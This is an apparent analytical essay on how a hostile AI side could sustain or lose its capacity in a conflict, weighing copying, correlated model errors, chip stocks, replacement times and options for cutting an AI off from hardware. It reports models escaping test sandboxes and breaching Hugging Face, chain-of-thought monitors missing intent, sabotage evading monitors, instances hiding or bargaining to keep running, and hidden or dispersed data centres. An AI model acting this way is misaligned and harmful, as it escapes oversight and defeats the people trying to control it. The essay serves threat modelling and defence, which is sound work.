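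Better pilots would also have crashed less. Japan lost about 50,000 aircraft during the war, and more than 60% of these losses happened outside combat, in training, on delivery flights and so on. If expert pilots had prevented half of those, Japan would have kept at least 15,000 more aircraft, which is more than it had left when it surrendered. (This is probably generous, since some would have broken down whoever was flying.)

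Even if every pilot had survived, the Luftwaffe would still have had to build and fuel its aircraft. In May 1944 it wrote off about half of its single-engine fighters, and a force that loses half its aircraft every month can't hold more than about two months' production. Aircraft losses could far exceed pilot losses. According to one fighter group's May report in *Defeat*, the group had 34 aircraft on average and wrote off 34, while 12 of its pilots died or went missing. Its pilots made 17 parachute jumps, and two of them jumped twice. Pilots were therefore already partly reusable, and a pilot flying by remote control would be reusable every time.

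After the raids on the fuel plants, even a thousand copies of an ace would have been grounded for lack of fuel. Carl Spaatz, the American bomber commander, picked some targets because the Luftwaffe would have to defend them, which let his escorts kill its pilots. If those pilots had been copyable, this would have destroyed only airframes, and Spaatz would have had even more reason to start attacking fuel early. The same reasoning favors attacking an AI side's hardware.

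### When a unit stops fighting

A force can also lose while it still has plenty of soldiers. Military planners have often assumed that a unit stops functioning once it has lost a fixed share of its people, usually 25%, 30% or a third. *Decision in Battle*, a RAND report by Helmbold (1971), notes that several models for evaluating weapons had such "breakpoints" built in. The earlier example in which people gave up below 60 units also assumed a breakpoint.

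Dorothy Clark tested the idea that a battalion can no longer carry out its mission after a fixed percentage of casualties, using 1954 data analysis of 44 American infantry battalions from seven engagements in Europe. Wainstein (1986) recounts in *The Relationship of Battle Damage to Unit Combat Performance* that she found the idea a gross oversimplification which the combat data didn't support. However she presented the figures, casualties alone couldn't explain why battalions differed so widely in their ability to carry out a mission. She listed eleven other factors, including the condition of the troops at the start, the tactical plan and the enemy's opposition. Failures of leadership, fire support and reinforcement, and communications seemed to matter most often.

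In a second study, published in 1966, Robert Best questioned whether casualties were the cause. Units that had lost more people tended to advance more slowly, but a slow advance also leads to more casualties because it keeps a unit under fire for longer.

Wainstein collected 54 actions, from the First World War to the Falklands. In 11 of them a formation collapsed, surrendered, stalled, or had to leave the line, after losses that ranged from almost nothing to 56%. In the other 43 it kept attacking or defending despite losses that he describes as heavy to appalling. The cases show that units can keep fighting after losses far beyond the usual thresholds, but not how often units break, because he used whatever cases had data. At Neuve Chapelle in 1915, the Second Scottish Rifles attacked with 700 men and lost 469 in a day. Within ninety minutes all but two of the officers were dead or too badly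 wounded to continue, and private soldiers took over as leaders.

The same percentage loss can also remove a different share of the fighters in different armies. In the American Civil War, 93% of the Union army had combat roles, but by the 1980s fewer than 30% of American soldiers did. A modern division that loses a tenth of its people may therefore have lost a third of its fighters.

Replacements restore a unit's numbers more easily than its effectiveness. Wainstein suggests that a battalion which stayed effective after losing 30% of its men might become less effective if raw recruits quickly filled the gaps. The recruits don't know how the others work, and officers and sergeants get killed leading them. One German regiment in Russia had lost nearly 5,000 men by early 1944 and received fewer than 3,000 replacements, who were poorly trained. Its commander reported that personal relations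 had become impossible to maintain. Soldiers also wear out without being wounded. In a British exercise in 1976, troops who didn't sleep at all were militarily useless after three days.

Wainstein lists five losses that can put a unit out of action: people, equipment, supplies, command and morale. He considers morale the most important, since nothing else explains why some shattered units fight on. British bomber crews are an extreme case. Murray's *Conclusion* reports that, of the men who served long enough to have a chance of completing a tour, 51% died on operations and only 24% came through unharmed.

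### What goes with a lost instance

When an AI instance stops, its skill survives in the weights, so its loss cannot start the vicious circle the Luftwaffe faced, in which instructors were scarce and novices crashed on take-off.

What the instance had learned since it started is less secure. A model's weights normally don't change while it runs, so its knowledge of the current job is held in its context, the record of what it has read and done so far. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied software teams in which each AI agent had its own context. Agents didn't share their reasoning or chat history and could learn from one another only through messages or files in a shared folder. If such an agent is destroyed, anything it hadn't written down or sent is lost. An agent that saved its work every hour would lose half an hour of it on average, which might matter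 much more in a battle than in an office.

When an ace pilot was killed, the lessons he had learned in combat were lost too, except those he had taught others. An AI side could collect the records of all its instances, including many of the lost ones, and train a new version on them, so every later copy would benefit. But this training takes a lot of computing power, which an AI side under attack would also need for running instances.

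Four of Wainstein's five losses have clear counterparts for AI. Instances, hardware and power can all run out, and a broken network could leave thousands of working instances without direction. The fifth, morale, has a more doubtful counterpart, because an instance needs no sleep and a replacement needn't remember watching its predecessor fail. Models' ability to write convincingly about fear and grief, which they learn from human writing, doesn't show that losses would affect them as they affect soldiers.

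Whether copies would accept destruction depends on their goals. An instance that only wants some result in the world loses little if another copy can carry on, but one that wants to keep itself running may hide or try to make a deal. Copying would cause problems for an AI side with the second kind of goal, because "keep me running" refers to a different instance in each copy. A thousand identical instances could then have a thousand conflicting aims, and some might surrender to save themselves. People trying to make the AI side give up would have much more leverage over these instances than over ones that only want a result in the world.

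Japan's suicide pilots suggest how much a force gains from willingness to die alone. By 1944 Japanese commanders had few skilled pilots left, and flying an aircraft into a ship took little skill. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, pilots flew 2,550 suicide missions between October 1944 and the end of the Okinawa campaign, and 475 of them hit a ship or caused damage with a near miss. A force of willing AI copies could use expert pilots for such attacks without permanently losing any of them. It would still lose an aircraft in each attack, or more than five for every hit or damaging near miss at the Japanese success rate.

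### The cost of being identical

Copies of an ace AI pilot share its blind spots as well as its skill. If people discover a weakness that disables one instance, it may disable every instance running the same model. In that case, fast copying won't help, because each replacement starts with the same flaw.

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working against any one model. An AI side that runs only that model has a 10% chance of losing its whole force. If it divides its force equally among five unrelated models, it still loses 10% on average, but the chance of losing everything falls to one in 100,000, while the chance of losing at least a fifth rises from 10% to 41%. With spare copies of the other models, it could replace a lost fifth within minutes, so it would be much better off dividing its force.

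Researchers call the general problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising it in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than a mix of noisier, independent judgements, because they all make the same mistakes.

Copies of a language model do make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between any two copies' errors, ρ, was about 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

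effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For N = 10 this gives about 1.4, and adding more copies barely raises it, since the formula can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or 1.43 here. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies all scored between 66% and 70%, while a single copy working alone scored 70.2%. By the formula, even Karnofsky's 317 million copies would provide fewer than one and a half independent opinions on a question of this kind. They could still do 317 million different jobs, so this limits their collective judgement much more than their labour.

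Begin and colleagues traced much of the effect to preference training, which trains a model to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Mixing models from different families lowered it to 0.40. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. An AI side could therefore add some variety among its copies with little effort, though the experiments used small models and questions designed around common misconceptions.

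Running several companies' models might add less variety than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training data and similar training methods are possible reasons. Begin and colleagues also cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of more than 350 models, as evidence that shared errors are widespread and increase as models become more capable.

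Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that a claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement independent models would show, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Models can also be wrong together without any of them having a flaw, as good forecasters are when an event that everybody reasonably thought unlikely happens. Giving the same wrong answers is also different from sharing a weakness that an opponent can exploit. The studies make it plausible that one discovery could work against many models at once, but none tested this in a conflict.

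An AI side might also recover quickly from a flaw in its weights, because it can fix the flaw and restart every instance from the corrected file. An army that discovers a dangerous habit has to retrain its soldiers one by one, which can take months. The AI side would need a system that the flaw hadn't disabled to make the correction, which is another reason to keep a few different models.

### Whether copies check one another

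Teams of people catch some of their members' mistakes, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams made up of copies of a capable model often don't. In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running the same Anthropic model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Nobody could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

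With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the program from a team of nine copies scored 59 percentage points lower on catching sepsis than the program from a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, so ability alone doesn't predict how a team will behave. Teams that missed more patients also saved more money, so a low score doesn't mean poor programming, but it does show that nine copies of a model can make a very different choice from one.

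Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

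Debate can make copies slightly more accurate if most of them are honest. Begin and colleagues measured 74% accuracy when nine honest copies debated with one instructed to mislead them, better than a single copy alone. With one honest copy against nine misleading ones, accuracy fell to 44%, worse than guessing. An AI side whose instances trusted one another could therefore suffer badly if an opponent corrupted enough of them.

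To remedy diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anybody's work. This brought the teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. An AI side could organise itself the same way, but it would depend heavily on whichever instance was in charge. If that instance failed, its replacement would have the same skill but would know only the parts of the plan that the failed instance had written down.

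## How much AI hardware exists and how quickly it could be replaced

An AI side that restarts its instances immediately is always as large as its hardware allows. The earlier model used invented numbers for that limit and for how fast the AI side could rebuild its hardware. Real figures exist for both, but they are estimates and go out of date quickly.

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because buyers need time to install them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it needed only weeks. About 16 million were running at the end of the year if the average lag was three months, or about 12 million if it was six.

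Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs. This omission matters more than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

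In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI chip sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Its earlier estimate was 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months, but that average included the rush after ChatGPT's release. If the newer pace holds through 2026, companies will sell roughly 33 million H100-equivalents this year, bringing the total to about 53 million. Google's chips fit the trend. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 0.8 million a year earlier.

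### From chips to workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. One digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches a person's working day, on tasks the AI can already do. OpenAI's leading model at the time was GPT-5, so Epoch AI first worked out how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day.

OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents running models for users. Chips doing this work reach perhaps 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gives around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures point to the lower part of that range. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Software that calls the model directly adds a quarter more, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two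 methods and estimated 19 trillion.

The second step, estimating how many tokens equal a human working day, is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. But a GPT-5 token may achieve less than a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, so a full working day would take 800,000 to 8 million. That lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

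A third method divides the same computation by the computing power of a human brain, which Epoch AI takes to be 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Method | What one worker uses in a day | OpenAI's digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain's computing power | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 116,000 |

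Epoch AI describes the brain-based estimate of 116,000 workers as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only about 60 times smaller. Part of the difference between the two estimates is because the brain-based method counts 24 hours of thinking a day for each worker. Counting eight hours instead gives about 350,000 workers.

The rest of the gap exists because GPT-5 needs less computation than the brain estimate assumes. At human thinking speed, it would produce about 8 tokens a second, which takes between 0.8 and 5 trillion FLOP per second, or 200 to 1,200 times less than the brain estimate of 10¹⁵. However, it uses more tokens than a person would, which cancels out much of this advantage. Karnofsky's estimate of 10¹⁴ falls in between and would give OpenAI about 1.2 million workers. The token method is the better guide because it starts from an existing model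 doing real tasks. But it counts only tasks the model can do, and GPT-5 could not have replaced 7 million employees.

At OpenAI's rate of about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide could have supported around 230 million workers. This estimate is very rough, since scaling up Epoch AI's interval the same way gives a range of 13 million to 10 billion.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The last column below assumes that Kimi needs as many tokens per working day as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

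| Text the model reads per request | Tokens produced per second | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 216 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

The model rereads its context for each new token, so with a longer context the chips have to move more data and can handle fewer requests at once. An instance directing a long operation has a lot to keep track of, so an AI side at war would probably be closer to the bottom row than the top, unless its instances worked from short summaries.

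### The copies in "AI 2027"

The *AI 2027* scenario rests on the hardware forecast in Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expected the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027 and the leading AI company to hold 15% to 20% of them. That company would use only 6% of its computing capacity, about 1 million H100-equivalents, to run AI researchers, because the researchers also need chips for their experiments.

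The forecast puts these researchers on about 10,000 very large chips that the company designs with AI's help. The number of copies depends on how fast each one has to run. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes of a chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory. About 11 terabytes are left for contexts, enough for 440 separate streams of work. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 streams at 45 tokens a second each. If the company instead spread each set of weights over ten chips and gave it only ten streams, the same thousand chips would run 1,000 streams at 1,350 tokens a second each.

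Dean calls each stream a copy, although hundreds of streams can share one set of weights. Because of this sharing, each added copy needs little extra hardware, but losing one chip could stop 440 copies.

Dean's table gives 600,000 copies for the end of 2027, each running at 430 tokens a second, about 50 times human thinking speed. (The summary of the same forecast rounds this up to a million copies.) Together, the copies in the table would do as much thinking as about 31 million people at normal speed. The number depends on several guesses, and the boldest is that the model shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion weights during 2027 while becoming vastly more intelligent than people.

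Dean's hardware forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, slightly below Epoch AI's estimate of sales, and 40 million by the end of 2026, which now looks too low. Dean called the section on how the company would divide up its chips a best guess, and a higher chip count doesn't make that guess more reliable.

### Replacing half the stock

In the last quarter of 2025, chip companies sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. This is consistent with Epoch AI's records, which total about 3.9 million for the previous quarter.

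If a war destroyed half of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then but left the factories, power stations and data centre buildings intact, replacing the lost 10 million at 4.5 million a quarter would take just under seven months. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take about five months.

In late 2026, replacing half the stock would still take about seven months. Half of 53 million is more than 26 million, and factories would be making about 11 million a quarter. The time stays about the same because stock and output are growing together. If sales levelled off while chips kept accumulating, replacing the same share would take longer each year.

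The result is far more sensitive to damage at the factories.

| Share of chip output that survives | Time to make 10 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months |
| 50% | 13 months |
| 10% | 5.6 years |

It also assumes one side gets every chip the world makes. A side that got only a tenth of full output would wait 5.6 years too, even if every factory were intact.

Replacement would cost much more if the buildings had been destroyed too. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 700,000 H100-equivalents, had 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. About fourteen of those would house 10 million H100-equivalents, cost $500 billion and need 16 gigawatts of power capacity. Companies could afford this in peacetime, when they are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres.

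### What holds up chip production

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, and few companies make either part. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the memory, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging.

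Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that memory and packaging, rather than processors, limited production in 2025. TSMC had spare processor capacity for AI because it also makes chips for phones and other products. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and would need no more than about 40% by 2027 even if AI chip output doubled every year. A country at war could divert that capacity from phone chips to AI chips, but it could divert less packaging capacity, because most of that already served AI chips.

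This spare capacity would be of little help to anyone who lost access to Taiwan. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are still on the island, and whoever lost access to them would lose most of the world's output at once. Huawei has its own production chain in China because American export controls shut it out of TSMC. At its late-2025 rate of 132,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, Huawei alone would need about 19 years to make 10 million. Other plants would surely expand in that time, but a new chip factory takes years to build even when ASML is delivering machines normally. Lee's point about unwritten knowledge also applies to engineers who have to start again somewhere else.

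### Power and buildings

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated that a stock of about 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, cooling and the rest of the site roughly double that power draw.

If an attack destroys chips but spares the site, the replacements can use the existing power supply, and installing them takes weeks or a few months. If it destroys the site's substation, restoring power requires new transformers, which lower the grid's voltage to a level the site can use. Manufacturers generally build the largest transformers to order, so a side that lost many at once couldn't replace them from stock.

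If a whole site is lost, the construction and power-connection times given earlier apply to its replacement, though the two can overlap. Part of the wait for power is time spent in a queue, and a government at war could move a data centre to the front.

Builders can work much faster when they have power and money. According to Epoch AI's records, Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI, grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in about five and a half months. But replacing 10 million H100-equivalents in the same time would take a hundred such projects at once, all competing for the same electricians and equipment.

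| Task | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Installing chips in a working site | weeks to 3 months |
| Making 10 million H100-equivalents with all factories intact | 7 months |
| Constructing a large data centre | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Getting a new power supply in the United States | 4 years on average |
| Replacing TSMC's Taiwanese plants | several years at best |

If the factories are intact, electricity is the slowest of these and therefore limits replacement, at least for anyone who needs new sites. If the Taiwanese plants are gone, chip production almost certainly becomes the limit, because there are many ways to generate power but very few to make an advanced processor. The seven-month figure is therefore close to a best case, since it assumes a war that destroys chips and hardly anything else.

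### Wear and tear

Chips also fail in normal use. AI hardware generally lasts several years, but people in the industry disagree about how many, and most of the world's AI chips are too new to show which estimate is right. More than half of the AI computing capacity that existed at the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

In peacetime the failure rate hardly matters. If 10% of a stock of 20 million chips failed each year, factories producing at the late-2025 rate would replace those 2 million in under seven weeks. The failure rate is much more important for a side with no new supply. That side would still have half its chips after 13.5 years if 5% failed each year, after 6.6 years at 10%, and after 3.1 years at 20%. Even at 20%, the AI side would have a long time to fight, so people couldn't count on waiting for its chips to break, though its pumps, fans and power equipment might fail sooner.

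The figure of about four years sometimes used in discussions of chip lifespans is the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. It reflects the arrival of better chips, so an AI side cut off from new chips would have no reason to retire the old ones.

### Whose chips they are

These figures cover the world's total stock of AI hardware, and no AI side would start a conflict with all of it. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of that capacity runs things like advertising systems and video recommendations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity the leading developers were using in December 2025.

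| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies.

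If OpenAI's models alone had turned hostile at that point and somehow kept every chip they were running on, they would have had about 11% of the world's running capacity and no factories. People would have kept more than 14 million H100-equivalents, with other companies' AI to run on them, and could have added the equivalent of OpenAI's entire stock every five weeks. The AI side would therefore have had a smaller reserve and a slower replacement rate. The comparison reverses only if most AI systems act together or the hostile system can seize chips that belong to others.

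Capacity is becoming more concentrated, which makes the first case slightly less reassuring each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of running capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that their share will double in two and a half years if their capacity grows fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. The smugglers were people with buyers, warehouses and money, but if that many chips can be moved across a border illegally, a hidden AI headquarters with 100,000 chips is conceivable.

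### More work from the same chips

An AI side could also recover without new hardware by getting more output from the chips it still has. Chips spend less time waiting for memory when many users share each fetch of the model's weights. Epoch AI finds that the total output of a rack of 72 GB200 chips keeps rising until about 870 people are using it at once, if their requests are short. Engineers can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them in a single pass, which raises output by a further 1.6 to 2 times.

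The leading companies probably use these methods already, and further gains from them are limited. In Epoch AI's model, a rack with typical inefficiencies produces about 400,000 tokens a second. Perfect use of the hardware would raise that to around 640,000, or 1.6 times as much. Bigger gains have to come from models that do the same work with fewer weights or fewer tokens.

If AI efficiency tripled every year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, an AI side that lost half its chips could run its original number of instances again after about seven and a half months. The world's factories would need almost exactly as long to replace the chips. However, the AI side would have to use some of its remaining chips for research, and the human side could apply the same improvements to every chip it still controlled.

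## Whether people could cut AI off from its hardware

While the owner's staff control a data centre, they can deny it to the AI side by stopping the instances or cutting the power, and the chips will still work when turned back on. This is the least destructive way to reduce how many copies the AI can run. It fails if nobody notices the danger in time, or if the AI has already moved to machines the staff can't reach.

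### Emergency brakes at the AI companies

OpenAI needed such a brake in July 2026. During tests of their hacking ability, its models escaped the isolated computers they were working on and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen signs of trouble in late May, when an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July a service crashed, and the security team blocked some of the agents' access, but the people in charge didn't understand what the agents had been doing. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July.

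The models were running in OpenAI's own tests the whole time, so the company could have stopped them on any of those days, but it didn't know it needed to.

OpenAI has since extended its use of AI monitors that read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Automatic shutdown is still only a goal. The monitors also depend on models writing down what they intend, and Fortune cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect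 a model's real aims.

Anthropic has concentrated on whether its monitors can spot sabotage at all. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, describes a test in which a monitor had ten tries at catching each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20, so on a single try it would catch between 23% and 47% of them on average. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the figures don't give a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

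Even a perfect alarm would help a company stop only the instances on hardware it controls. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. The switch can stop a single request or all of a company's agents, but an AI running on servers it had found for itself wouldn't need those credentials.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a more ambitious proposal for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Cancelling the licence would take away an AI's computing power without cutting off the electricity or networks that people need. Versions of the technology exist, but Axios reports that engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated tampering, and that every country with access to such chips would have to cooperate.

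Because most AI chips are new, a rule requiring licence locks on new chips could cover much of the stock quickly. If every chip sold in 2026 had come with a lock, about 62% of the computing capacity ever sold would have one by the end of the year. But the 20 million H100-equivalents sold earlier would still run without a licence, and a hidden headquarters would need only a small fraction of them. Whoever controlled the licences could also switch off the AI systems people were using to defend themselves, so the licensing office would need strong protection.

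### A few large sites or many small ones

If an AI side has hardware that the hardware's owners no longer control, people have to find each site and cut it off. How hard this is depends largely on how many sites there are. Suppose the AI side has 10 million H100-equivalents, divided equally among its sites.

| H100-equivalents per site | Sites in total | Sites to close to halve the AI ceiling |
|---|---|---|
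| 700,000 (Amazon's Indiana site) | 14 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 8 (one server) | 1.25 million | 625,000 |

A real AI side would probably have a mixture of very large and small sites. If very large sites held 80% of its capacity, people could remove that share by closing about a dozen sites. The remaining 2 million H100-equivalents, at 1,000 per site, would be spread across 2,000 sites, which is the dispersal Karnofsky expected. The first large cut in the ceiling would therefore be much easier than the rest.

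Dispersal would make things harder for the AI side too, because it would need guards, power and repairs in thousands of places. Connections between distant sites are also slower than those inside one building. Some of the largest models need a whole server of eight high-memory chips to run one instance, so chips in ordinary computers would be of little use for them.

The strikes on AWS data centers in the Gulf show how long physical damage can keep a site out of action. Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the US military. Drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

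| Date in 2026 | State of the AWS sites |
|---|---|
| Early March | Three sites damaged; AWS expects a "prolonged" recovery |
| 30 April | Both regions still unable to support customers' applications; AWS has suspended billing |
| Mid-September | Bahrain region offline; data held only in one of the three UAE zones lost for good; no date for full service |

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the damage. In May, Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) estimated that full recovery would take nearly six months. Amazon couldn't restore the sites in that time, even though it is one of the world's richest companies and had intact factories and suppliers elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is now considering putting data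 centres underground.

The strikes also exposed a weakness in spreading hardware over several nearby buildings. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that two of the three availability zones in the UAE failed together, which defeated the standard backup plans. For many sites to give an AI side much protection, they would therefore need to be far apart, with separate power supplies and connections.

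Even a successful strike on a data centre reduces the number of AI copies that can run at once only by the number the destroyed hardware could support, and people lose whatever else was running there.

### Three last resorts

Closing sites one at a time may be too slow against an AI that has copied itself worldwide. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that the United States could perhaps take alone, at short notice and with global effect. He assumes an extreme case in which the AI imminently threatens both human well-being and the US government, and can survive without human maintainers. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, although he thinks they would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets.

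**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics across a wide area. To cripple a rogue AI, the pulses would have to ruin enough of its hardware or power supply, and Vermeer doubts that they would. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength about tenfold. Large computing facilities might therefore escape much of the damage, and nobody can find out how much without setting off a real pulse. The attack would also take many warheads, about 150 in his deliberately extreme example of hitting a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse.

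The power grid is more vulnerable than the chips because its long wires pick up more of the energy. People could therefore black out their own cities while the AI's servers survived behind thick walls, and an AI with backup power or shielded robots could keep operating. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

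**Global internet shutdown.** This would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself onto more machines and its scattered instances from working together. It would not destroy any chips. Vermeer considers disrupting how networks direct traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and the exchanges where networks meet.

Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has few central points of failure. To stop the flow of traffic, the US government would need control of most of the largest network companies, many of which are abroad. The directory that translates site names into numerical addresses might be easier to disable, but a capable AI could use the addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and even then traffic would probably slow down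 rather than stop.

An internet shutdown would cut people off from services that depend on it, including parts of finance, public safety, traffic control, industry and the armed forces. People would also have to track down the remaining AI copies without using the internet to coordinate. An AI side with a large data centre could keep its instances working together over the building's own network. The shutdown might stop the AI side from gaining computing capacity, but the only capacity it would remove is that of scattered machines that couldn't do useful work on their own.

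**AI against AI.** Vermeer discusses two kinds of specialised AI that could be used against a rogue AI. What his colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to break into machines that a very capable opponent was defending, and adapt faster than it did.

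People might be unable to control a program sent to hunt the rogue AI without restricting its independence so much that it loses. An off switch would help people regain their computers afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it first. People would also be letting another self-spreading program loose on the machines they depend on.

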